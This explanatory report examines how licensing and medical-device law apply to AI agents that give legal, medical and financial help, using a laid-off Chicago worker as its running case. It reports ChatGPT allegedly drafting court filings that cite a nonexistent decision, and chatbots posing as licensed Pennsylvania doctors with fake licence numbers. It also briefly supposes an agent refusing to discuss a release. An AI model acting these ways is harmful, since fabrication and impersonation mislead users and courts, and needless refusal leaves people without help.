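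Before the court ruled, Dela Torre also filed a subpoena and several other motions in the closed case. The court refused to reopen it in February 2025, finding that second thoughts were no reason to revive a settled lawsuit. In March she added Nippon Life to a separate lawsuit she had begun against two other companies. She filed dozens of documents there, one of which cited a court decision that doesn't exist. Nippon Life says ChatGPT wrote or helped write the filings in both cases. Part of its evidence is stylistic, such as a scales-of-justice icon that appears both in the filings and in ChatGPT's answers. In its complaint, the company accuses OpenAI of practising law without authorisation, interfering with the settlement and abusing the legal process.

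OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also argued that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that it was the job of the judge in her cases to deal with bad arguments. Nippon Life replied that it was suing the company, not the chatbot, and that a company is responsible for its product. Kalish finds OpenAI's position inconsistent because it presents ChatGPT both as a tool that widens access to justice and as a word predictor that can't give legal advice.

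OpenAI's strongest argument is that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself, since nobody needs a licence to write their own motion. But that right doesn't extend to an unlicensed helper, and Kalish thinks a friend who had given the same help would clearly have broken the law. The argument that ChatGPT isn't a person is weaker, because a company built it and offers it to the public. If courts accepted that argument, the ban on unlicensed practice would apply to a friend but not to software that gives the same advice to millions of people.

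An earlier ruling gives OpenAI some support. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York considered whether a lawyer who sorted documents under strict instructions was practising law, and reasoned that work a machine could do entirely by itself was not legal practice. Machines at the time could sort documents but not write a motion. If judges applied the same reasoning now, the definition of legal practice would narrow as AI improved.

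A ruling might not settle when an agent's drafting becomes the practice of law. Nippon Life sued under the older Illinois statute, which lawmakers wrote with unlicensed individuals in mind, instead of the 1917 Act on corporations. OpenAI could therefore win because of the statute Nippon Life chose.

### England and Wales

In England and Wales, an agent needs no licence to write the severance letter. The *Legal Services Act 2007* restricts only six "reserved" activities to authorised people: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents (mainly about property), probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may give legal advice or draft a contract. But if the worker were in London, the agent could not complete the deal alone, because an agreement to give up statutory employment claims generally binds an employee only after an insured independent adviser,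 such as a lawyer or a trade union official, has advised on it.

Firms that want to do reserved work can apply to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors. In 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. It charges £2 per letter and acts only for claimants, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025).

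The Solicitors Regulation Authority checked how the law firm Garfield would review work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system can't suggest case law, because language models often invent it, and it takes each step only after the client has approved it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a lawyer also checks model-written documents before they go out. Philip Young, Garfield's co-founder, told Thomas that lawyers so rarely change anything that human review may soon add more risk than it removes.

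In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. It follows fixed decision paths and doesn't use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. Like Garfield, the first such firm, it does narrow, standardised work. The SRA could examine Garfield's whole service in advance because it does only one thing. It would be much harder to examine an agent this way if it might draft a debt claim, a will or a severance letter.

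The English approach has its own gap. A customer of an authorised firm can complain to the Legal Ombudsman, but a customer of an unregulated provider can't, so two people who receive the same bad letter could have different remedies.

### People without lawyers

The main argument for letting agents do legal work is that most people who need a lawyer never get one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in a year. They got no help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that affected them substantially. Many people already use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. If the Chicago worker can't afford a lawyer and the agent refuses to discuss the release, the worker may sign by Friday without knowing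 about the 21 days.

On the other side, licensing imposes duties as well as testing knowledge. Lawyers must keep confidences, avoid conflicts of interest and refuse to file baseless claims, or they can lose their licences. Some of these duties protect people other than the client. Dela Torre's lawyer told her that the case was over. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT wrote the motion anyway, and the insurer and the court had to deal with the filings.

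Clients' conversations with lawyers are also privileged, so an opponent generally can't obtain them. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a criminal defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude were not privileged. If the severance dispute reached court, the employer might ask to see the session, including the worker's question about the medicine.

The case for the ban on unlicensed legal practice is strongest for court filings and other steps that are hard to undo or that burden others. It is weaker for explaining an offer to someone who would otherwise sign it without reading it. American definitions of legal practice mostly treat the two alike.

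### Utah and Arizona

Utah has tested a looser system since 2020. Its regulatory sandbox lets approved companies offer legal services that would otherwise break the rules, while a court office collects data and complaints. Permission depends on how a company delivers its services. In August 2020, for example, the Utah Supreme Court (2020) considered a recommendation to let the firm 1Law provide services through software with a lawyer involved.

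Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, found that companies in the sandbox had provided 76,216 services by January 2024. Clients had made 14 complaints, or about one for every 5,400 services. Nine of the complaints alleged a harm that Utah tracks, such as a wrong legal result. Three audits found no substantial harm. The evaluators' employer, the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), estimated in its *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* that each dollar invested produced between $1.17 and $1.71 in social value.

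These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about AI agents. Clients often can't tell that legal work was poor, so a low number of complaints doesn't prove that the work was good, and nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary law firms. IAALS also designed the model on which Utah based its sandbox. Most importantly, lawyers delivered about 79% of the services, whereas a general-purpose agent would work without a lawyer. Utah authorised only one company in its "high innovation" category, which covers services without a lawyer's involvement, and that company never opened for business. Utah has since narrowed the sandbox to services aimed at people who lack legal help, and the pilot ends in 2027. Washington State's Supreme Court approved a similar pilot in December 2024.

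Since 2021, Arizona has licensed "alternative business structures", which are law firms with owners who aren't lawyers. It had 114 active licences at the end of 2024 (Arizona's Committee on Alternative Business Structures, *Committee on Alternative Business Structures Calendar Year 2024 Annual Report*, 2025). Licensed businesses include LegalZoom, the accounting firm KPMG and the law firm of the AI company Eudia.

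The state intended the programme to make legal help cheaper. But in early 2026 an investigation by The Arizona Republic found many consumer complaints, conflicts of interest and poor oversight (LawNext, *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest*, 2026). In March the state's judicial council voted to require these firms to provide legal services themselves, not just refer clients elsewhere, and to do at least some of their business in Arizona (Bloomberg Law, *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business*, 2026). The Arizona Supreme Court later found that one applicant, DMX Partners, lacked a sufficient connection to the state, although a divided committee had recommended approval (*Administrative Order No. 2026-98*, 2026).

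An AI company could use an Arizona licence to own a law firm and give the firm's lawyers an agent to work with, but the licence would not allow the agent to practise law without them.

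## When does an agent's health information become medical practice or a medical device?

The Chicago worker first asked whether a prescribed medicine was causing a symptom. Two bodies of law may apply to the agent's answer. States license the people who practise medicine, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A state would look at what happened in the session and whether anyone diagnosed the worker without a licence. The FDA would look mainly at what the agent's maker meant the software to do.

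### Diagnosis without a licence

Illinois defines medical practice by conduct. Its Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence from diagnosing, or trying to diagnose, another person's ailment, and separately forbids them from recommending a treatment in the hope of payment. Suppose the worker's symptom is a rash. An agent that repeats the side effects printed on the drug's label only passes on published information. If it asks when the rash began, what else the worker takes and whether there is a fever, and then concludes that the drug is the probable cause, it has followed the steps of a diagnosis. Telling the worker to stop taking the drug would be recommending a treatment, and the monthly subscription could count as payment.

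It is less clear that the Act applies to the company. Illinois issues medical licences to individuals, and its courts generally forbid business corporations from practising medicine, although the state's supreme court exempted licensed hospitals in 1997. An AI company couldn't get a licence, so to comply it would need a doctor to take responsibility for each diagnosis. It could also argue, as OpenAI did against Nippon Life, that software isn't a person and so can't practise a profession.

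### The device test

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis", cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. A device maker may have to register with the FDA, follow manufacturing rules, report malfunctions and, for many products, submit evidence before selling them.

The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that the agency applies the test to each function of a product, whatever machine the product runs on. One app can therefore contain a device alongside functions that aren't devices. This works for an app with a separate symptom checker, but in a general agent the same model answers the question about the rash and the question about the $60,000, so the FDA has no distinct medical function to examine unless the maker builds one.

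Whether the product is a medical device then depends on its intended use. The maker's own description of the product is the obvious evidence. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile list other evidence the FDA can use, including the product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about how customers use it.

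Licensing law regulates what someone does, but whether a product is a medical device depends on its maker's intent. An agent could diagnose thousands of people a day without being a device if its maker can show that it never intended the agent for diagnosis.

### Software for clinicians and software for patients

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a version that corrects a minor point. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

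- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA states that, under the third condition, software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device, even if the same software would not when used by doctors. As with the fourth condition, the concern is whether the user can judge the recommendation. A doctor who sees "probable drug reaction" can check it against the guidelines and the patient's history and reject it, but most patients can't. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion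 too much, which gets worse when a decision is urgent. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the fourth condition even when doctors use it.

The distinction makes sense as a judgement about who can catch an error, but it applies the strictest rule to tools for patients, who have the fewest alternatives. The FDA softens the rule by choosing not to enforce device requirements against many low-risk patient tools. Its list of these tools includes software that reports side effects and drug interactions based on a patient's age, diagnosis and current medicines, and software that turns a checklist of common symptoms into a list of possible conditions, with advice on when to see a professional.

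The table applies these rules to the worker's rash, assuming that the maker intends the software for medical use, that a doctor using it could check its reasoning, and that the decision isn't urgent.

| What the software does | If a doctor uses it | If the worker uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the known side effects and interactions of the worker's medicines | Not a device | May be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
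| Lists possible causes of the rash | Not a device | May be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against simple symptom checklists |
| Names the medicine as the one probable cause | A device in principle, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate | A device |
| Analyses a photo of the rash | A device | A device |

The last row covers even an ordinary phone photo, because the FDA treats any picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. An agent that accepts images can move from the first row to the last within a minute if the worker types a question and then attaches a picture. The FDA's list of tolerated tools describes programs with fixed questions and fixed reports, so it offers little guidance on an agent that does all four things.

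### General wellness products

A second exclusion covers software for a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, says the agency does not intend to examine such products if they are low-risk. These products may help with sleep, fitness, weight or stress, and may mention a few chronic conditions, such as type 2 diabetes, where healthy habits are known to help. A product does not qualify if it offers guidance meant to direct medical care or names diagnostic thresholds. The worker's question is about a drug and a symptom, so the answer could not qualify.

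The January version gave makers of wearable devices more freedom. A watch may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without FDA review if it is non-invasive, the maker offers the estimate only for wellness, and the estimate doesn't prompt a particular medical step. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, described the policy more loosely, saying that companies whose software is "simply providing information" could do so without FDA regulation, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that the agency didn't want people changing their medicines because of a screening tool. The worker might do that after reading the agent's answer, even though the answer contains only information.

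Supporters of light regulation cite cost and access. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) notes that people can already upload their lab results to ChatGPT, and quotes an estimate that widespread use of AI could save 5% to 10% of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. That estimate covers AI throughout the health system, including hospitals, so it doesn't show what consumer chatbots alone would save. The argument about access is stronger in the worker's case, because the worker is about to lose health insurance and a doctor's visit may soon cost more than the subscription.

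### ChatGPT Health and the maker's disclaimer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later. Both let people connect medical records and data from wearable devices to a chatbot, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*. OpenAI describes its product as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments, and says it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's usage policy rules out medical advice as well as tailored legal advice, Law360 reported when FDA advisers met in November 2025.

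Martin and Peile think these statements don't keep ChatGPT Health out of the device rules. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and the Petrie-Flom Center article treats the lack of a barrier to using the health product for diagnosis as part of its design, and so as evidence of intent. This is the weakest step in the argument, because search engines also let people look up symptoms and nobody infers that Google intends to diagnose them. The product's other features are better evidence of intent. OpenAI built a separate health service, gave it a medical name and invited users to load their records into it, so it can hardly describe medical use as incidental. A general agent that has no health mode and is asked about a rash is in a stronger position.

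The American Medical Association (AMA) wants a technology's regulatory status to depend on what it does rather than on how its maker describes it. It made this argument in letters to Congress in April 2026, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, which summarises a STAT report. It wants to stop companies from avoiding regulation by declaring that a product has no medical purpose. Such a rule would bring device law closer to licensing, because both would depend on the function performed. It would also make every general agent a possible device, since almost any of them will answer a medical question.

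MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's oversight under present policy, and that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies stick to administrative tools and other uses that don't trigger device rules until the FDA explains what it will require. A company that openly sells a diagnostic chatbot needs the regulator's permission, while one that sells a general-purpose chatbot doesn't. British financial firms complained to Mills about a similar disparity.

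### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, presented the agency's paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as part of an effort to keep the US in the lead on medical AI (FDA, 2026). The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and that it doesn't consider whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

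The FDA's discussion paper would rank risk on two scales. One runs from software that only informs to software that acts by itself, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could cause. An agent that explains a common side effect would rank low on both. One that told the worker to stop a heart medicine, or cancelled the next refill, would rank much higher. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that this ranking doesn't settle whether a function is a device in the first place. The FDA's paper says that some agents may be devices and others not, depending on what they do, and proposes no separate rules for agents.

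The paper suggests that the company that makes the finished device would be responsible for evaluating it, even if another company trained the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA for device makers to rely on. The agency also suggests testing a medical agent's competence somewhat as examiners test doctors, with benchmark questions before release and monitoring afterwards, because nobody can test every possible conversation.

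Patients, clinicians and companies sent in hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Binding rules may be far off. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and its main guidance years after that.

### Fewer warnings

Chatbots warn people that they aren't doctors much less often than they used to. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models from several companies the same medical questions and images. The share of language models' answers to the questions that included a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. For models interpreting medical images, the share fell from about 20% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the model acknowledged that it wasn't qualified to give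 medical advice, so just telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

The fall in warnings doesn't prove that the answers became more dangerous. A warning on every reply teaches people to ignore it, and a specific instruction, such as "get help today if the rash blisters", may protect the worker better. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the companies' position that their products don't provide medical advice. The statement about purpose remains in the terms and launch announcements but has largely disappeared from the conversation, where a patient would read it.

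A disclaimer doesn't change whether a reply is a diagnosis under state law, just as it doesn't change whether advice about savings counts as personal. It can matter in device law, because it is evidence of what the maker intended.

### State laws on AI therapy

States have moved faster on mental health than on general medicine. Illinois enacted one of the first such laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in August 2025. Under the text quoted in *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (levon003, 2025), no person or company may provide, advertise or offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions. Violations can cost up to $10,000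 each.

The first of these rules is activity-based because it would apply equally to an unlicensed person. The limits on how therapists use AI are use-based because they would not apply to a therapist who worked without AI.

Other states targeted impersonation. Nevada's 2025 law forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care (Association of Health Care Journalists, *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care*, 2025). It also bans systems specifically programmed to deliver such care, a ban that probably doesn't cover general-purpose agents. California prohibits AI systems from implying that a licensed clinician oversees them when none does, and lets its professional licensing boards investigate (Yoo, Razmazma and colleagues, *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare*). The April 2026 version of SB 903, a broader California bill, would have reserved psychotherapy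 for licensed professionals (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont joined Illinois and Nevada in restricting AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Ruder, 2026). Colorado's law, which took effect on 12 August, also restricts licensed therapists' own use of AI (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Maine, like Illinois, requires a licensed professional to deliver any therapy that a company offers the public (Hooper Lundy, 2026).

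"Ban" is a loose word for this group, so counts differ. Tennessee and Idaho restricted how AI systems may represent themselves as mental health professionals (MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*), which is much narrower than forbidding them to give therapy. Moen (2026) counts six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine, in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, which an app maker published. The count excludes any law that Moen could not read on an official site.

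A general agent can easily obey a ban on impersonation by not calling itself a therapist. The Illinois rule is harder to obey because the Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. Suppose the worker mentions sleeping badly since the layoff and feeling worthless. An agent that suggests a walk and a regular bedtime is giving the kind of advice found in a self-help book. If it spends an hour questioning the worker's belief that the layoff was deserved, it is doing something close to cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression, even though the worker never asked for therapy and the company never advertised it.

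Federal policy is more permissive. The FDA's wellness guidance leaves stress-management software alone, and its TEMPO pilot lets participating companies launch without prior authorisation while they collect data on patient outcomes. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive. An exemption from the FDA's rules doesn't by itself override a state's licensing law, so a service in the pilot could still be unlawful in Illinois without a therapist in charge.

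New York requires safeguards instead of imposing a ban. Its law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires them to detect signs of self-harm, refer the user to a crisis line, and remind users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Operators that don't comply face fines of $15,000 a day (Quartz, 2026). The rule is use-based and aimed at bots that act as friends or romantic partners, so it may not cover an agent that mostly handles money and paperwork.

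### Enforcement

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. Since February, a state task force had been looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. The state's case relies heavily on a bot that gave a false state medical licence number. Reporters at Spotlight PA then tried the same approach on other platforms, describing symptoms to doctor characters and asking for a diagnosis. Bots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false number (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*).

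The reporters chose or created doctor characters and then asked for credentials, so the test shows what these sites allow, not how often ordinary users meet a fake doctor. Even so, a false licence number gives a regulator simple evidence, because nobody has to decide whether the conversation amounted to a diagnosis. The state does face that harder question when an agent never claims to be a doctor but confidently tells the worker that the drug caused the rash, and that answer may do more damage.

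### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in letting software perform an act that normally needs a medical licence. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. A state office can suspend specific rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions, much as Utah's courts did for legal services. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes some riskier ones, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone.

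Before the launch, Doctronic told the state that its AI had chosen the same treatment as doctors in about 99% of 500 urgent-care cases. This is weak evidence for the pilot, because agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients did well, and urgent care is a different task from renewal. The main danger in renewal is missing a new reason to stop a drug, which the worker's rash could be. A more useful test would compare how often the software and ordinary clinics renew a medicine that the patient should no longer take.

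Clinical safety researchers writing in STAT (*Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*) welcomed the prospect of easier refills but warned that medicine is unprepared for autonomous tools. The pilot's main protection is its narrow scope. Utah could list the medicines, set the number of reviewed cases and name one responsible company because it knew in advance what the software would do. It could not write such conditions for an agent that might receive any medical question. Utah's waiver covers only state law, so the FDA could still decide that the software is a device.

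### Britain and the European Union

British law mostly restricts the title of doctor and particular acts, such as prescribing, and doesn't forbid unqualified people from giving medical advice, so device law matters more there than licensing. The official guidance, *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, classifies software by its output. Software that picks out the conditions matching a patient's symptoms, or shows how likely each one is, may be a device. Software that lists every matching condition in alphabetical order, or only directs the user to a GP or hospital, probably isn't. A language model tends to produce the first kind of output, because it picks the most likely explanation and leaves out the rest. The guidance makes no exception for software used by doctors.

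The EU's *Medical Device Regulation* also starts from the purpose the manufacturer states in the product's labels, instructions and advertising, an approach the EU AI Act borrows for its own categories. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an independent body before sale, whether a doctor or a patient uses it. However, under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in health care. The developer of a general-purpose agent can rely on that statement in Europe much as it relies on intended use in the US, though less easily once it launches a version that invites patients to upload their records.

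## Does regulation by activity break down when one session crosses several of these lines?

The table follows the Chicago session from start to finish, on the assumption that the agent answers every request in full. The last column gives the argument the operator would probably make if the authority objected.

| What the agent does | Who might object | Trigger | The operator's likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
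| Says the medicine probably caused the rash | The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses doctors | Diagnosing another person's ailment | Software isn't a person, so it can't practise medicine |
| Gives the same answer | The FDA | Software that its maker intends for diagnosis | The maker says the agent is not for diagnosis |
| Recommends how to invest the $60,000 | The SEC or the state securities regulator | Advising others on securities for compensation | The answer is general information, like a newsletter |
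| Places the trades | The SEC, and FINRA for any broker involved | Carrying out securities transactions for others | The worker decides and a licensed broker executes the orders |
| Explains the release and drafts the reply | The Illinois Supreme Court's disciplinary commission | Applying the law to one person's facts | The worker is representing themselves and using a tool |

Each defence is reasonable by itself, but they are hard to reconcile. The operator has to claim the investment advice as its own writing for the general public to present it as a newsletter, but it defends the trades and the letter by describing the agent as a tool that carries out the worker's decisions. It can argue both because they concern different acts. Four or five authorities would hear the arguments in separate cases, perhaps years apart, and nobody would compare them.

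### How often people ask for this kind of help

Requests like the worker's are common. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and its *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million a month ask about money. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that users ask 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance. Legal questions seem to be rarer. In the survey for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 47.0% of respondents had used ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, 35.3% for personal finances and 12.7% for legal guidance.

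Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in about 6% of a million Claude conversations sampled from March and April, users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. The count leaves out requests for objective information, so it understates how often people bring up these subjects. Some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

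A study by the Social and Language Technologies Lab, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, found that in more than half of Claude conversations, people handed over work that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money.

None of these figures shows how many sessions cross from one field into another. Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so it would have counted the Chicago session only once. The closest evidence comes from within a single field. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) found that 25.3% of the real chatbot conversations they studied, in which people sought legal guidance, covered more than one area of law. Sessions as varied as the Chicago worker's may be unusual, but with hundreds of millions of users, even a small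 share would be a large number of sessions.

### Licences come first, and the activity changes mid-session

Reed and colleagues note that most financial regulation requires a firm to have authorisation before it provides a service. That assumes the firm knows which service it will provide. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a restaurant that uses an AI model to take orders. The use seems harmless until customers ask the same system about life-threatening allergies.

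An operator could try to detect each crossing as it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that its software checks at ten points in a session whether the next reply would be a regulated activity, and is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten decisions are right is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so almost one session in five would contain a mistake. Real errors would probably cluster, because software that misclassifies a worker's situation once is likely to do so again. If the errors always occurred together, 98% of sessions would be free of them.

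Real detectors do worse than 98%. Mohseni and Spanakis had an AI model label 2,122 conversations, then had two reviewers check 200 of them. The best detector they trained to follow a conversation message by message correctly classified about 86% of those 200 after the last message. At that rate, ten independent decisions would all be right in only about 22% of sessions. A leading model would probably do better, since this detector was small enough to run on a consumer's device. But the detector had an easier job than a lawyer would, because it only had to spot a request for guidance, not decide whether the answer would be the practice of law.

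Screening only the opening message wouldn't solve the problem, because in 31.4% of the conversations that sought legal guidance, the request came later, though the researchers did not check those labels by hand. Strict screening would also block many harmless questions. Another of the researchers' detectors caught 79 of the 84 conversations that sought guidance, but it also flagged 26 of the 116 that didn't.

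A company could avoid most of this by getting every licence it might need. Many American financial firms are both brokers and investment advisers, one British authorisation can cover several activities, and some people are both lawyers and accountants. A company with all the necessary licences would only have to work out which duties apply at each turn, so misclassifying a reply might breach a duty but wouldn't be unlicensed work. Human professionals also handle conversations that cross these lines. An accountant who hears about a client's divorce can discuss the tax and send the client to a lawyer for the rest.

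This works in finance, but not for the rest of the Chicago session, because Illinois generally bars business corporations from practising medicine or law. If doctors and lawyers took responsibility for the answers, the agent would lose much of the speed and low cost that attract people to it. State legislatures could create a licence for companies that offer AI advice, but they would then have to decide how to examine a service whose uses nobody can list in advance. The SRA did not face that problem with Garfield, nor did Utah with Doctronic.

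### A stated purpose may not match actual use

Developers try, at least in their written policies, to keep licensed advice out of their products. In October 2025, OpenAI banned the use of its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, a move that Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes as a way to shift liability to users.

The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November and is narrower. It forbids customers to build or offer AI tools that give other people tailored advice of this kind without involving a professional, so it doesn't cover the Chicago worker, who asks only for themselves. Another clause forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include employment, finance, law and medicine. An agent that trades alone could break this clause, but one that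 waits for the worker's approval probably wouldn't. The reviewer doesn't have to be a professional, so the worker may be checking work they can't judge.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for high-risk uses. Its *Usage Policy Update* explains that legal and financial services for consumers need human oversight and must disclose that they use AI. These requirements don't apply to business-to-business services.

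These policies govern what customers do with the models and give a regulator little information about what the developer's own product does. OpenAI's personal finance feature, for example, lets ChatGPT see a user's balances, investments and debts at more than 12,000 financial institutions and remember goals the user has mentioned. OpenAI advertises "more personal and complete" guidance but says it does not replace professional financial advice. The feature can't move money, but whether investment advice is personal matters in both American and British law, and OpenAI markets the feature as personal. Similarly, Anthropic says it hasn't designed Claude to provide medical guidance, but in its own study, health was the subject on which people most often wanted guidance.

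EU law has the same difficulty. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on systems with high-risk purposes, such as hiring. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it isn't settled whether a provider can escape that category by describing its agent's purpose differently, or whether authorities may look at how people use it. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant documents, including the instructions and the terms of service. A carefully worded exclusion could still protect a company whose users ignore it.

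Most licensing law applies to acts, regardless of the label or the tool. Under American credit law, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must give specific reasons, "whoever or whatever decided", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. The federal consumer finance agency published guidance in 2022 and 2023 confirming that this duty applies when lenders use complex models. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the duty remained because it comes from the statute. The mismatch between purpose and use matters mainly where legislators or regulators have made purpose part of the test, as in device law and in the FCA's view of general-purpose AI.

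Legislators can change those tests. The AMA has asked Congress to define devices by function, and Britain has brought buy-now-pay-later lending under financial regulation. Governments also use existing sectoral law to regulate general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified 101 relevant laws and policies, of which 25 covered a single sector. All 25 came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions, and the other ten relied on general AI rules. In finance, even non-binding guidance tends to work because the regulator already supervises the firms, but that supervision doesn't cover an AI company that has never applied for a licence.

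The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a less optimistic conclusion about existing law. It used legal analysis by the law firm AWO to test the law in England and Wales on AI assistants, and found "no meaningful protection" against the harms they cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* adds that there were significant gaps in all four scenarios examined. In one, a companion chatbot gradually made its user's political views more intolerant. Talking about politics is not a licensed activity, so no amendment to licensing law would cover that harm. The Chicago worker's requests are much closer to existing definitions.

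### The right answer in one field depends on another

Investing the whole $60,000 may look suitable to someone who overlooks the $18,000 bill. If the worker invests everything in shares and the market falls by 30% before the bill arrives, the $60,000 becomes $42,000, and $24,000 is left after the bill. A worker who had kept $18,000 in cash for the bill and invested the other $42,000 would have $29,400 left, which is $5,400 more.

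The answers are linked in other ways too. If the employer agrees to pay another $18,000, the worker can invest all the savings after all. But it may be better to ask the employer to pay the worker's health insurance premiums instead. Federal law generally lets people laid off by companies with at least 20 employees stay on the employer's health plan for up to 18 months if they pay the premiums. Paying those premiums might cost the employer less than $18,000 and still get the treatment covered. An agent that knew the whole situation could suggest this, but an investment adviser who was only asked about funds probably wouldn't.

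There is evidence from health care that an answer can look safe until someone considers who asked. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had another company's AI model rate the safety of the replies twice. The model saw only the recent messages for the first rating, but for the second it also had a profile of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, including illnesses, family situation and finances.

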